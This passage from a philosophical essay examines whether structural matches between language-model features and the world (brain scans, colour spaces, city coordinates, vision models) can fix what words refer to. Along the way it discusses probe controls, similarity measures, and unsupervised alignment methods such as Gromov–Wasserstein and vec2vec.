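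They allow one possible exception. The meaning of a word like "and" or "or" may consist entirely in its relations to other expressions, so a model that had learned those relations would have learned its whole meaning. Newman's objection doesn't arise for such words because, unlike "Lyon", they don't stand for a thing that we would have to single out.

Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues replied to this passage in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023). They compared 14 models from the BERT, GPT-2 and OPT families with two sets of brain scans, one from eight people reading from a Harry Potter book and the other from 19 people listening to stories. The models are all small or old by today's standards, and the largest had 30 billion parameters.

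The scans came from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and is too slow to isolate a single word. The researchers therefore averaged the scans from a short period around each word, giving the most weight to the nearest ones. This produced a list of numbers, one for each small block of brain tissue, or voxel. To get the model's vector for the word, they ran the story's sentences through the model and averaged the activations wherever the word appeared.

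Next they looked for the rotation that brought the brain vectors closest to the model's vectors for the same words. They fitted it on about 950 words, then used it to rotate the brain vector for each held-back word into the model's space and checked whether the right word was among the ten nearest. The Harry Potter text has 1,291 different words, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Vectors from fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, succeeded less than 7% of the time. The best language models reached about 25%. Larger models generally did better, and two other methods of comparison showed the same trend.

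Li and colleagues argue that Newman's objection applies only if we claim that *some* relation produces the match. They specified two relations, linking each word to its nearest neighbours in the model's space and doing the same with the brain scans, and then checked whether the two networks of links agree. They say the relation is in fact the same on both sides, which is the remedy Newman himself proposed.

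The first part of this reply succeeds. Newman's construction always gives a perfect match, whereas Li and colleagues' best models missed the right word in about three tests out of four. Logic does not guarantee a match that can fail so often, so the fact that it succeeds far more often than chance is a discovery. (The score measures how well a rotation lines up the two sets of vectors rather than how well the networks of neighbours agree, but a perfect rotation would make them agree.) Coelho Mollo and Millière are therefore wrong if they mean that matches of this kind are trivial to find. They may still be right that a match is not enough for reference, because even a match that is hard to find can fit several things.

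### Is it the same relation?

It is harder to accept that closeness in a model and closeness in a brain scan are the same relation. One depends on the activity of artificial units and the other on blood flow. They are the same only in that researchers apply the same formula to the numbers from each. By that standard, "taller than" and "more expensive than" are also the same relation, because both become "greater than" once we write heights and prices as numbers. Almost anything we can measure would then stand in the same relations as almost anything else.

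Newman described a different remedy, which appealed to closeness in space and time. Closeness was supposed to be the same relation among unperceived events as among percepts, not just the same formula. But he warned that it would take "a good deal of further argument" to show that the resulting theory was true.

Li and colleagues don't need this part of the reply, though. Newman required only that the relation be definite, and under his definition of shared structure the two relations can be of quite different kinds. In one of his examples, dots joined by lines have the same structure as people who know one another.

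Specifying a relation also involves choosing a measure of closeness, and different measures can give a word different neighbours. Suppose a model has the vectors (1, 1), (1, 2) and (10, 10). The nearest neighbour of (1, 1) is (10, 10) by cosine distance, because they point in the same direction. It is (1, 2) by straight-line distance, so the vectors alone don't determine a single structure.

Li and colleagues chose a measure that corrects for vectors that lie close to almost everything, which is sensible when the task is to retrieve words. Their experiment shows that distances measured this way help researchers match words with scans, but not that the language models or the brains use those distances. This matters because Li and colleagues say that structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the distances.

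Some of the match may also come from the stories themselves. Words close together in a story share many of the same scans after averaging, so their brain vectors will be alike. The model's vectors for those words may also be alike because they come from the same sentences. Averaging over several sentences reduces this effect, but not for a word that appears only once. FastText's vectors don't depend on the story, which could explain part of their lower score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the slowness of the scans may have distorted their results.

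Even if none of the match came from this source, it would be a match with people's responses to words. One word the researchers retrieved at the first attempt was "Potter". Harry Potter doesn't exist, so that match can't depend on a feature's resemblance to him. For real things, too, the experiment compares features with brain activity, not with the things themselves. A brain's response to "Lyon" may well be about Lyon, but presumably that is because the person has been there or heard about it from others. A feature can have the same structure as that response without having the same history.

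We could also compare features directly with the world, and specify the relation just as carefully. One researcher might compare a model's vectors for cities with distances in kilometres, another with people's estimates of those distances, and a third with how often the names occur together. Each comparison could fail, so each would be informative if it succeeded. But all three could succeed, and the choice of comparison would not change what the features are about.

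Even a perfect match could not distinguish between two relations that hold between exactly the same pairs, because features that match one match the other equally well. Bueno and Meier point out that "is taller than" and "is neither shorter than nor the same height as" hold between the same pairs, though they are arguably different relations. Likewise, wherever people are right about which of two cities is nearer to Lyon, "is nearer to Lyon" and "is nearer to Lyon in most people's opinion" hold between the same pairs of cities.

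A researcher can specify one of these relations by naming it. The word "kilometre" picks out a unit of distance because of how people use it, not because it shares a structure with distances. Naming the relation makes the researcher's claim about the features definite and testable, but it does not show that the features themselves pick out distance rather than opinion.

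## How much freedom do probes and similarity scores leave?

Newman could always find a suitable relation because he was free to write down any list of pairs. A researcher who compares a language model's features with latitudes or colours has much less freedom, but still chooses the weights of a probe, the layer of the network and the measure of similarity. We can calculate how good a match these choices would produce on their own, and check whether the reported matches are better.

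### What a linear probe can always fit

To predict a city's latitude, a linear probe takes the activations that the city's name produces, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the intercept:

prediction = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub> + *b*

Here *d* is the width of the layer, the number of entries in each activation vector. An algorithm fits the probe by adjusting *d* weights and one intercept, *d* + 1 numbers in all, to bring its predictions as close as possible to known latitudes.

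Suppose that *d* is 2 and that three cities have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If their targets are 5, 9 and 2, a probe with weights 4 and −3 and intercept 5 predicts all three exactly, and some probe would do the same for any other three targets. But for a fourth city at (1, 1), this probe must predict 4 − 3 + 5 = 6, so a perfect fit to all four is possible only if the fourth target is 6.

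In general, a linear probe with an intercept can fit any targets exactly for up to *d* + 1 items in general position. This condition means that no item's vector lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that runs through the others. The proof has four steps:

1. To fit *n* items exactly, we have to solve *n* linear equations for *d* + 1 unknowns. The coefficients in each item's equation are its *d* activations, followed by a 1 for the intercept.
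2. These equations have a solution for any targets if no row of coefficients is a weighted sum of the other rows.
3. Suppose that one row were such a sum. Every row ends in 1, so the weights in the sum would have to add up to 1. The item's vector would then lie on the flat space through the other vectors.
4. General position excludes this, so there is a solution whatever the targets are.

Two well-known studies fall on opposite sides of this limit. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied 18 English colour terms in language models, including four with widths from 256 to 768. A probe on even the narrowest of these has 257 adjustable numbers, so it could perfectly fit the 18 terms to unrelated values, such as the prices of 18 books. A perfect fit would therefore be as uninformative as Newman's relation.

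In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used 39,585 places and models with widths from 4,096 to 8,192. Even for the widest model, there were almost five times as many places as adjustable numbers in the probe, so it could not fit arbitrary coordinates exactly.

It could still partly fit them. Researchers often measure fit by *R*², the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for. If we repeatedly shuffle the targets among *n* items and fit an unrestricted probe, the average *R*² is *d*/(*n* − 1), because *n* targets can vary around their average in *n* − 1 independent ways and the weights can reproduce *d* of them. For the widest model and all the places, this is 8,192/39,584, or about 0.21. So a probe could account for about a fifth of the variation in meaningless coordinates if we tested it on the same places we used to fit it.

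### New items and random labels

The obvious safeguard is to test the probe on items we didn't use to fit it. Li and colleagues did this in the brain-scan study by testing their rotation on new words. If the targets are random, the targets used for fitting can't help predict the held-out ones, so *R*² on the held-out items will be around zero or below.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also limits a probe's freedom. Suppose two items differ in just one activation, 1.00 for one item and 1.01 for the other, but their targets are 0 and 10. An exact fit needs a weight of 1,000. The penalty discourages such a large weight, so the probe will tend to give similar predictions for similar activations.

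Testing a probe on held-out items does little to rule out memorisation if what the probe memorised in training also appears in those items. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Most of the words in the new test sentences had also appeared in the training sentences, so a probe could do well by memorising one part of speech for each word.

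To measure this, Hewitt and Liang designed a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and fitted the probes again. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
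| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the large non-linear one can learn nearly any labelling of the words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech.

Two later papers criticise the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are too unlike language. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when an untrained language model replaces the trained one, so the control does not measure the probe alone. We can still use a control task to find out whether a match is arbitrary,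 because for that we only need to know how well this probe can fit random labels to these activations, which the task measures.

Control tasks remain a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends them. But each one exposes only the shortcut that its designers had in mind. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from a model's internal states. They could do this by detecting only a state's position in the sequence, because success rates differ by position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control.

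### Colour terms

Abdou and colleagues used data from a study in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples, or chips. Every chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances approximate how different two colours look. The main language models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all trained on text. The researchers got a vector for each colour term by putting it into hundreds of template sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaging the activations. They also tried sentences from the web and the term on its own.

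One of their two methods was representational similarity analysis, which has no weights to fit:

1. For each term, find the average CIELAB position of the chips that people gave that name.
2. Make a table of how similar every two terms are in CIELAB, and another of how similar their vectors are in the language model. Eighteen terms make 153 pairs.
3. Correlate the two tables. Abdou and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which looks at two pairs at a time, such as red–orange and red–blue, and checks whether both tables make the same pair the more similar one. Tau is the share of comparisons on which the tables agree minus the share on which they disagree.

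The number of items matters here too. In the earlier invented example of red, orange and blue, the tables agree on all three comparisons, so tau is 1. But three pairs can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tables would agree perfectly one time in six.

With template sentences, BERT's best layer had a tau of 0.24, so the tables agreed on about 62% of comparisons. The highest score for any model was 0.33. When the researchers shuffled the colours, none of the correlations was significant, so the match is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. A similar match doesn't require a large language model, since fastText's fixed word vectors scored 0.23.

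Choosing the best layer also helps. For the bare word, BERT's best layer scored 0.16, but the average across its layers was only 0.01.

The other method was a regularised linear probe that predicted a chip's CIELAB position. The chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the names people had given it, weighted by how many people used each name. If 40 people called a chip "blue" and 11 called it "turquoise", "blue" had a weight of 40/51. Abdou and colleagues tested the probe on held-out chips and, as a control, shuffled the CIELAB positions among the chips. The probe accounted for far more of the variation in the real positions than in the shuffled ones. At the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, the difference was between 0.74 and 0.78. Abdou and colleagues concluded that the fit came from information in the colour-term vectors and not from memorisation.

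The counting result suggests that this conclusion is too strong. A linear probe's prediction for an average of vectors is the average of its predictions for those vectors. For the chip above, the probe's prediction is 40/51 of its prediction for "blue" plus 11/51 of its prediction for "turquoise". Because there are only 18 terms, the probe can assign each one whatever colour works best.

Without a penalty on its weights, the probe would make the same predictions if we replaced the model's 18 vectors with 18 random ones, even for held-out chips. The information about which chips look alike would come from the people who named them. Shuffling the CIELAB positions destroys that information, so the probe scores low in this control, but the control doesn't test how the model's vectors are arranged.

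The penalty makes the arrangement matter somewhat, because some assignments of colours need larger weights than others. Still, simple counts of which words occur near each colour term scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on the same test, not far below the language models. The similarity analysis is better evidence that the features match perceived colour, even though its scores look less impressive.

### Places and dates

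Gurnee and Tegmark took existing language models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families and fitted only the probes. They ran the name of each place through a model, recorded the activations at the last token, and fitted a regularised linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. They used the same method to predict the dates of historical figures' deaths, of works of art and entertainment, and of news headlines.

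The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama-2-70b. The last two columns give the error as the fraction of other items whose predictions land closer to an item's true position than its own prediction does. This error is 0 at best and 0.5 for random predictions.

| Data | Items | *R*² on held-out items | Error, region or period included in training | Error, region or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
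| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

An *R*² of 0.911 on held-out places is far higher than a probe could achieve with random coordinates. A non-linear probe with 256 hidden units did only slightly better, at 0.926, so the result did not depend on a very flexible probe.

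Gurnee and Tegmark saw a problem with this test. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country but no map of the world. A probe could give each country's feature a weight equal to that country's latitude. It would put each place at the centre of its country and score well on held-out places, but the arrangement of the countries would come from the probe's training data. The same method would work if we arranged the countries alphabetically instead. Newman's arbitrary relation would then pass the held-out test, just as memorised tags did for Hewitt and Liang's probes.

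Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out whole countries, states, boroughs or periods when fitting the probe. The error for world places more than doubled, to 0.164, but was still much lower than random. The probe generally put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. They took this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates. They admitted that the model might instead have features for regions that cross national borders.

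For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error nearly to the random level, so there is little evidence of a map of the city. The error rose least for dates, perhaps because the decades on either side of a missing one are still in the training data.

The paper does not report a control with random labels. Testing on held-out places makes a control with independent random coordinates unnecessary, because a probe could not predict such coordinates for places it was not trained on. A more useful control would move each country to a random position, keep its places together, and measure how much the score falls. If the score stayed near 0.911, country features alone could explain the original result.

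### Maps without limits

A linear probe has limited freedom because it can only add up weighted activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that limit, in tests of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. In these tests, researchers map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, copy part of the state from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

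Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, we can map any network to any algorithm for the task the network solves. Their assumptions are fairly mild, and the most important is that different inputs always produce different internal states. Roughly speaking, each state then works as a name for its input, so the map can assign that state whatever value the algorithm needs. Newman used a similar trick when he named each thing after a point on a map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this theorem with older philosophical arguments that, without further constraints, almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

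In practice the maps are not hard to find. Sutter and colleagues tested whether small language models complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana", using an algorithm that checks the order of the names. They found non-linear maps under which the models followed this algorithm perfectly, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Under a linear map, only a fully trained model came close to following it perfectly.

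However, the non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used new names. Again, the test had to hold out the right thing, whether names, words or countries.

If we allow only linear maps, the theorem no longer applies, but we have then assumed that the network stores information linearly, which is part of what we wanted to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and don't claim to have solved it. Requiring linearity is also not enough by itself, since a linear probe can fit anything to 18 colour terms. We have to judge a map's freedom against the number and variety of items we test it on.

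### Do models converge on the same structure?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared language models with vision models. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The score was the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, and Huh and colleagues proposed that all such models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, and they left open whether that was strong agreement.

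Some other measures of similarity have a much higher chance level. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed this for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities in two models. Its score for unrelated data grows with *d*/*n*, essentially the same ratio that determines how well a linear probe fits shuffled targets. Larger models are wider, which raises *d*, so they would seem to converge even if they had nothing in common. They also have more layers, which gives researchers who report the best-matching pair of layers more chances to find a high score.

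Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures, repeating the whole search through the layers, and finding the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. They counted only the excess over this threshold, rescaled so that a perfect match still scored 1. If the threshold were 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 would become 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

After this correction, the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on overall geometry.

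Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, replied that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and may not be very similar to it. When they searched among 15 million items, the share of neighbours in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the share fell much less for pairs of language models and pairs of vision models.

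With more items to choose from, a vision model's nearest neighbour for a picture of a car might be another car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. So the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Shuffling also can't show whether a similarity comes from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to each other by CKA (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). Networks with similar designs can process the same inputs in similar ways before any training.

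What the models converge on is a separate debate. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what that is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the problem of whether a frog represents flies or flies-or-bees, and argues that the hypothesis needs a stronger account of what fixes a representation's content.

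### Why a control does not pick the target

If a match survives the right controls, we can reject the idea that it is arbitrary. The better results for colours, places and dates pass that test, at least for broad structure. But the controls compare the real targets with scrambled ones, and scrambling the latitudes of cities destroys their match with the true map, with people's beliefs about the map and with the patterns of text. A low score on the scrambled data is therefore not evidence for one of the three over the others.

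Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument for convergence has a similar limitation. It assumes that events in the world correspond one-to-one with observations of them, such as pictures or sentences. Pairs of events then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do, so a model that captures one pattern also captures the other. The assumption explains why models trained on different data would converge, but it also removes any difference that could show whether they represent the events or the sentences.

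In reality, people's descriptions of the world differ from it in places, and we could check which of the two a model's features fit better there. But even if the features fitted the descriptions better, they could still be about the world and wrong about it, as in the case of Poland's capital.

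## Can structure alone show which feature goes with which thing?

Gurnee and Tegmark matched each activation to its city when they trained their probes, and Abdou and colleagues listed the colours in the same order in both of their similarity tables. If structure is enough to tie features to things, someone with unlabelled vectors and a table of distances between cities should be able to work out which vector goes with which city without this help. Researchers have tried this kind of matching with colours, words and pictures.

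### Searching through the matchings

Suppose we have three vectors, *p*, *q* and *r*, and know only that one is for Lyon, one for Marseille and one for Lille. The vectors are 0.4 (*p*–*q*), 0.6 (*q*–*r*) and 0.9 (*p*–*r*) apart (invented numbers). As fractions of the longest, the distances between the cities are about 0.33 (Lyon–Marseille), 0.67 (Lyon–Lille) and 1 (Marseille–Lille). For each of the six matchings, we can subtract each distance between cities from the distance between their vectors, square the differences and add them up:

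| *p* | *q* | *r* | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille | Lyon | Lille | 0.02 |
| Lille | Lyon | Marseille | 0.16 |
| Lyon | Marseille | Lille | 0.22 |
| Lille | Marseille | Lyon | 0.49 |
| Lyon | Lille | Marseille | 0.56 |
| Marseille | Lille | Lyon | 0.69 |

The first matching fits best, so we would guess that *q* is the vector for Lyon.

In general, let *X*<sub>ij</sub> be the distance between features *i* and *j*, and *Y*<sub>kl</sub> the distance between things *k* and *l*. A matching π assigns each feature *i* to a thing π(*i*), and we want the matching that minimises

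Σ (*X*<sub>ij</sub> − *Y*<sub>π(i)π(j)</sub>)²

over all pairs of features. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. It is hard because we can't score one assignment at a time. Whether Marseille is a good choice for *p* depends on what we choose for *q* and *r*. Ten items have 3,628,800 matchings, which a computer can check one by one, but for 93 items the number of matchings has 145 digits.

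Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport relaxes the problem. It lets us divide each feature among several things, giving a share Γ<sub>ik</sub> of feature *i* to thing *k*, and minimises

Σ (*X*<sub>ij</sub> − *Y*<sub>kl</sub>)² Γ<sub>ik</sub> Γ<sub>jl</sub>

An algorithm can then improve the shares in small steps. It may still get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a very different solution is better. Researchers therefore usually run it many times from different starting points.

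### Months, hues and ties

Even a perfect search can find several matchings that fit equally well if the structure has symmetries. A symmetry is a rearrangement of the points that leaves every distance unchanged. If the six distances between four points are all different, a symmetry has to send each pair of points to itself. The pairs A–B and A–C share only A, so A has to stay where it is, and the same goes for the other points. Of the 24 possible rearrangements, only the one that moves nothing is a symmetry. A square has eight symmetries, because we can turn it to four positions and flip it in each. Twelve equally spaced points on a circle have 24 symmetries.

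If two structures have a perfect matching, they have exactly as many perfect matchings as either structure has symmetries. This is because applying a symmetry after a perfect matching gives a perfect matching, and any two perfect matchings differ by a symmetry. For example, there are 479,001,600 ways to match twelve points on a circle with the twelve months. Structure alone rules out all but 24 of them, but it doesn't determine which of the 24 is correct. One of them swaps May with November, and another reverses the order of the months.

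Karkada and colleagues found that month vectors also contain faster waves, but these don't break the tie. If the statistics depend only on the interval between two months, so do the distances between the vectors, however many waves there are. Real text departs slightly from this symmetry. But if we know only the intervals between the months themselves, their structure is still perfectly symmetrical, and every matching of vectors to months has 23 others that fit exactly as well.

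If we know which vector is January's, only two matchings remain, with the months running around the circle in opposite directions. Labeling April's vector too would tell us which matching is correct, but labeling July's would not, because July is opposite January and stays in place when we flip the circle. We could also add more items instead of labels. If the vectors include one for "snow" and we know how closely snow goes with each month, we can pick out the winter months.

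Hues raise the same problem, an old one in philosophy. Suppose someone experiences each hue as other people experience the opposite hue, but learned to call tomatoes "red" like everyone else. If hues are evenly spaced around the colour wheel, this person will also agree with everyone about which hues are alike, so comparing similarity judgements cannot reveal the inversion.

Actual colours are less symmetrical. For example, the most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark, so swapping the two would disturb other similarities, and others might then detect an inverted person. But a lack of symmetry rules out only a reshuffling of the same experiences, not a person who has quite different experiences with the same distances between them. Those experiences would be a rival target.

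### Matching colours without labels

Experiments can measure how uneven colours are. Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used ratings of how different pairs of 93 colours look, from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for the same ratings, identifying each colour by its hex code, six characters that give its amounts of red, green and blue.

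The researchers then hid the names of the colours and ran the Gromov–Wasserstein search 500 times, keeping the solution with the smallest mismatch. A colour counted as correctly matched if its largest share went to the same colour on the other side. For comparison, they also computed distances from two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. Each row shows a comparison with people who have typical colour vision:

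| Compared with | Correlation, using labels | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% (85 of 93) |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

A random matching would get about one colour right. So for GPT-4 at least, colours are uneven enough for structure to identify nearly all of them. The table also shows that a high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct matching. LAB's correlation is nearly as high as GPT-4's, but matching without labels gives the wrong colour almost every time.

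The result is weaker evidence about text-trained models, partly because GPT-4 had also learned from images. GPT-3.5 got only 11 colours right, although many of its mistakes were between similar colours. The result also concerns the ratings GPT-4 wrote, and Kawakita and colleagues point out that its internal representations of colour may be different. A hex code also gives a model numbers to work with, though the poor results for RGB and LAB suggest that GPT-4 wasn't simply using one of those formulas.

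### Do more concepts make matching easier?

The snow example suggests that a larger set of items should be easier to match, because each item has more relations to identify it. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested this as an account of how children might learn words without anyone pointing at things. They built one set of vectors from words that occur together in web text, another from things that occur together in about nine million pictures, and a third from sounds that occur together in about two million audio clips.

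They sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy, from nearly all wrong to nearly all right, and measured how well the two similarity tables agreed under each one. They did not search for the best matching. For text and pictures, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.16 with ten concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

This shows that more accurate matchings tend to fit better, but a search for the best fit succeeds only if the correct matching fits best. Roads and Love call an incorrect matching misleading if it fits better than the correct one. On a scale from 0, where every incorrect matching is misleading, to 1, where none is, text and pictures scored 0.50 with ten concepts and 0.945 with 59. So even with 59 concepts, some incorrect matchings were misleading, and the search would have returned one of them.

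It might not have been badly wrong. Swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as pear and apple, lowered the agreement by only 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts of different kinds, such as pear and violin, lowered it by 1.31%. Structure therefore shows that a concept is a fruit more clearly than it shows which fruit it is. Adding the sounds as a third set also helped, especially when there were few concepts. With ten concepts, it raised the score from 0.50 to 0.61.

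The picture data consisted of labels that people and machines had attached to the pictures, so the data already divided the scenes into human categories. Roads and Love repeated the test with vectors that a neural network had computed from the pixels, and still got fairly high scores.

### Translating without a dictionary

Matching without labels has worked best between texts. Søgaard recounts how researchers first learned to align the word vectors of two languages from a small number of translated pairs, such as the numbers from 1 to 50 or a few dozen loan words. In 2018, Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues aligned them without any pairs in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. Their method trains two competing components. One learns to move, for example, French vectors into the English space, and the other learns to distinguish the moved vectors from real English ones. Training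 continues until the second can no longer distinguish them. We can then look up the English word nearest to each French one.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, notes that when such methods align languages, they can exploit shared words and word frequencies as well as distances. The methods still don't always succeed. Søgaard co-wrote a 2018 paper on why it is so hard to align two sets of *English* word vectors that come from different algorithms.

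Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, set a harder task. They worked with encoders, models that turn a whole passage into one vector, and gave their method, vec2vec, a million passages from one encoder and a million different passages from another. It therefore had no list of words to pair off. It had to learn a translation that met three conditions:

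1. The translated vectors must look like real vectors from the other encoder.
2. Translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original.
3. The translation must preserve the similarities between vectors.

When the researchers dropped the second or third condition in one test, accuracy fell to zero.

They then translated new vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the other encoder's vector for the same passage. When the encoders were built on different base models, the nearest candidate was the right one in 82% to 100% of cases. Standard matching algorithms, including Gromov–Wasserstein, did little better than chance on these encoder pairs, even though the researchers gave them vectors for the same passages on both sides. Since vec2vec succeeded, the structure must have contained enough information to match the vectors, and the standard algorithms failed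 to find it.

But vec2vec is unreliable. With unrelated encoders, only three of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, which is fair only if we can recognise a good run without looking at the true pairs. When they moved from encyclopaedia text to patient records, accuracy between unrelated encoders fell to between 1% and 60%.

Dar replaced the competing networks with a simpler procedure. It sorts each encoder's vectors into clusters, matches the cluster centres by solving a quadratic assignment problem, and uses the matched centres as reference points for placing the other vectors. It then fits and refines a linear map. The procedure matched or exceeded vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 passages instead of two million. So broad themes are enough to start the matching, at least between encoders that learned from similar kinds of text.

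### Matching pictures with words

Pictures should be a better test, because a vision model can learn from photographs without captions. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) used ten classes of object, such as cats and aeroplanes. For each class, they averaged a vision model's vectors over the pictures and a language model's vectors over several phrases. With only ten classes, they could check every possible way of matching the two sets of averages.

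Most pairs of models scored above the 10% expected by chance. In one comparison using DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, the matching with the smallest mismatch was entirely correct every time. Three approximate methods settled on other matchings and averaged between 18.5% and 38% correct on the same problem. So when an approximate method fails, the structure may still be enough to determine the correct matching.

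But the researchers had already sorted the pictures into the right classes. When they let an algorithm group the pictures by itself and matched the groups with the words, the best accuracy was 51.1%. For larger problems, they could accurately match many sets of up to about 40 classes, but they had chosen those sets by using the true pairing to find classes on which the two models agreed. They hid the pairing only for the search. Schnaus and colleagues conclude that existing models do not let us match arbitrary concepts, partly because of symmetry.

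A paper from late 2026, *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, supports that conclusion for individual pictures. It tested three methods on photographs and their captions, without any known pairs. It reports that all three did about as badly as chance, and concludes that a handful of known pairs is necessary.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) is more optimistic. It finds that vec2vec is close to random between pictures and text, but that Dar's method recovers a good deal of the correspondence and a new method recovers more. On average, the new method ranks about 15% of the other candidates ahead of the correct one, compared with 22% for Dar's method and 50% for random matching. The figure is 0.06% for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with their captions.

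These results are compatible. If 15% of the candidates rank ahead of the right caption, we will hardly ever pick it out of thousands, but we can often tell what kind of thing is in the picture. The new method put pictures into the correct one of ten classes 47.4% of the time without labelled examples. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) proposes using collections of encoders to make such matching reliable, much as Roads and Love's third set of vectors helped to match their first two.

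Better algorithms may not close the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models share broad categories but not the details, and that longer captions helped only up to a point. There may be no single correct matching, since one picture can have many good captions and one caption can suit many pictures. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that separately trained vision and language models remain far less alike than two vision models or two language models.

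### Can a matching give words their meaning?

Since 2022, Søgaard has used results like these to argue, against critics such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, that a language model can learn from text alone what words refer to. His first premise is that the vector spaces of language models have nearly the same structure as representations of the world from other sources, such as vision models and brain scans. His second is that we can align two spaces with nearly the same structure using few labelled pairs, and often none. It follows that we can connect a model's words with those other representations with little or no help from labels.

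In one thought experiment, a radio receives talk shows and has a single-pixel camera. It learns which colour words occur in similar contexts from the talk, and how colours vary from the camera. Nobody on air is describing what the camera records, so the radio can't learn "yellow" by hearing the word whenever something yellow appears. But if the words and the camera's readings have the same structure, and that structure isn't too symmetrical, the radio can work out which word goes with which colour.

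The first premise is plausible if "nearly" is read loosely. The second holds for many pairs of text models, but between text and pictures it has held only for broad categories and for small or carefully chosen sets. So a model trained on text might learn in this way that "pear" stands for some kind of fruit, but not which kind.

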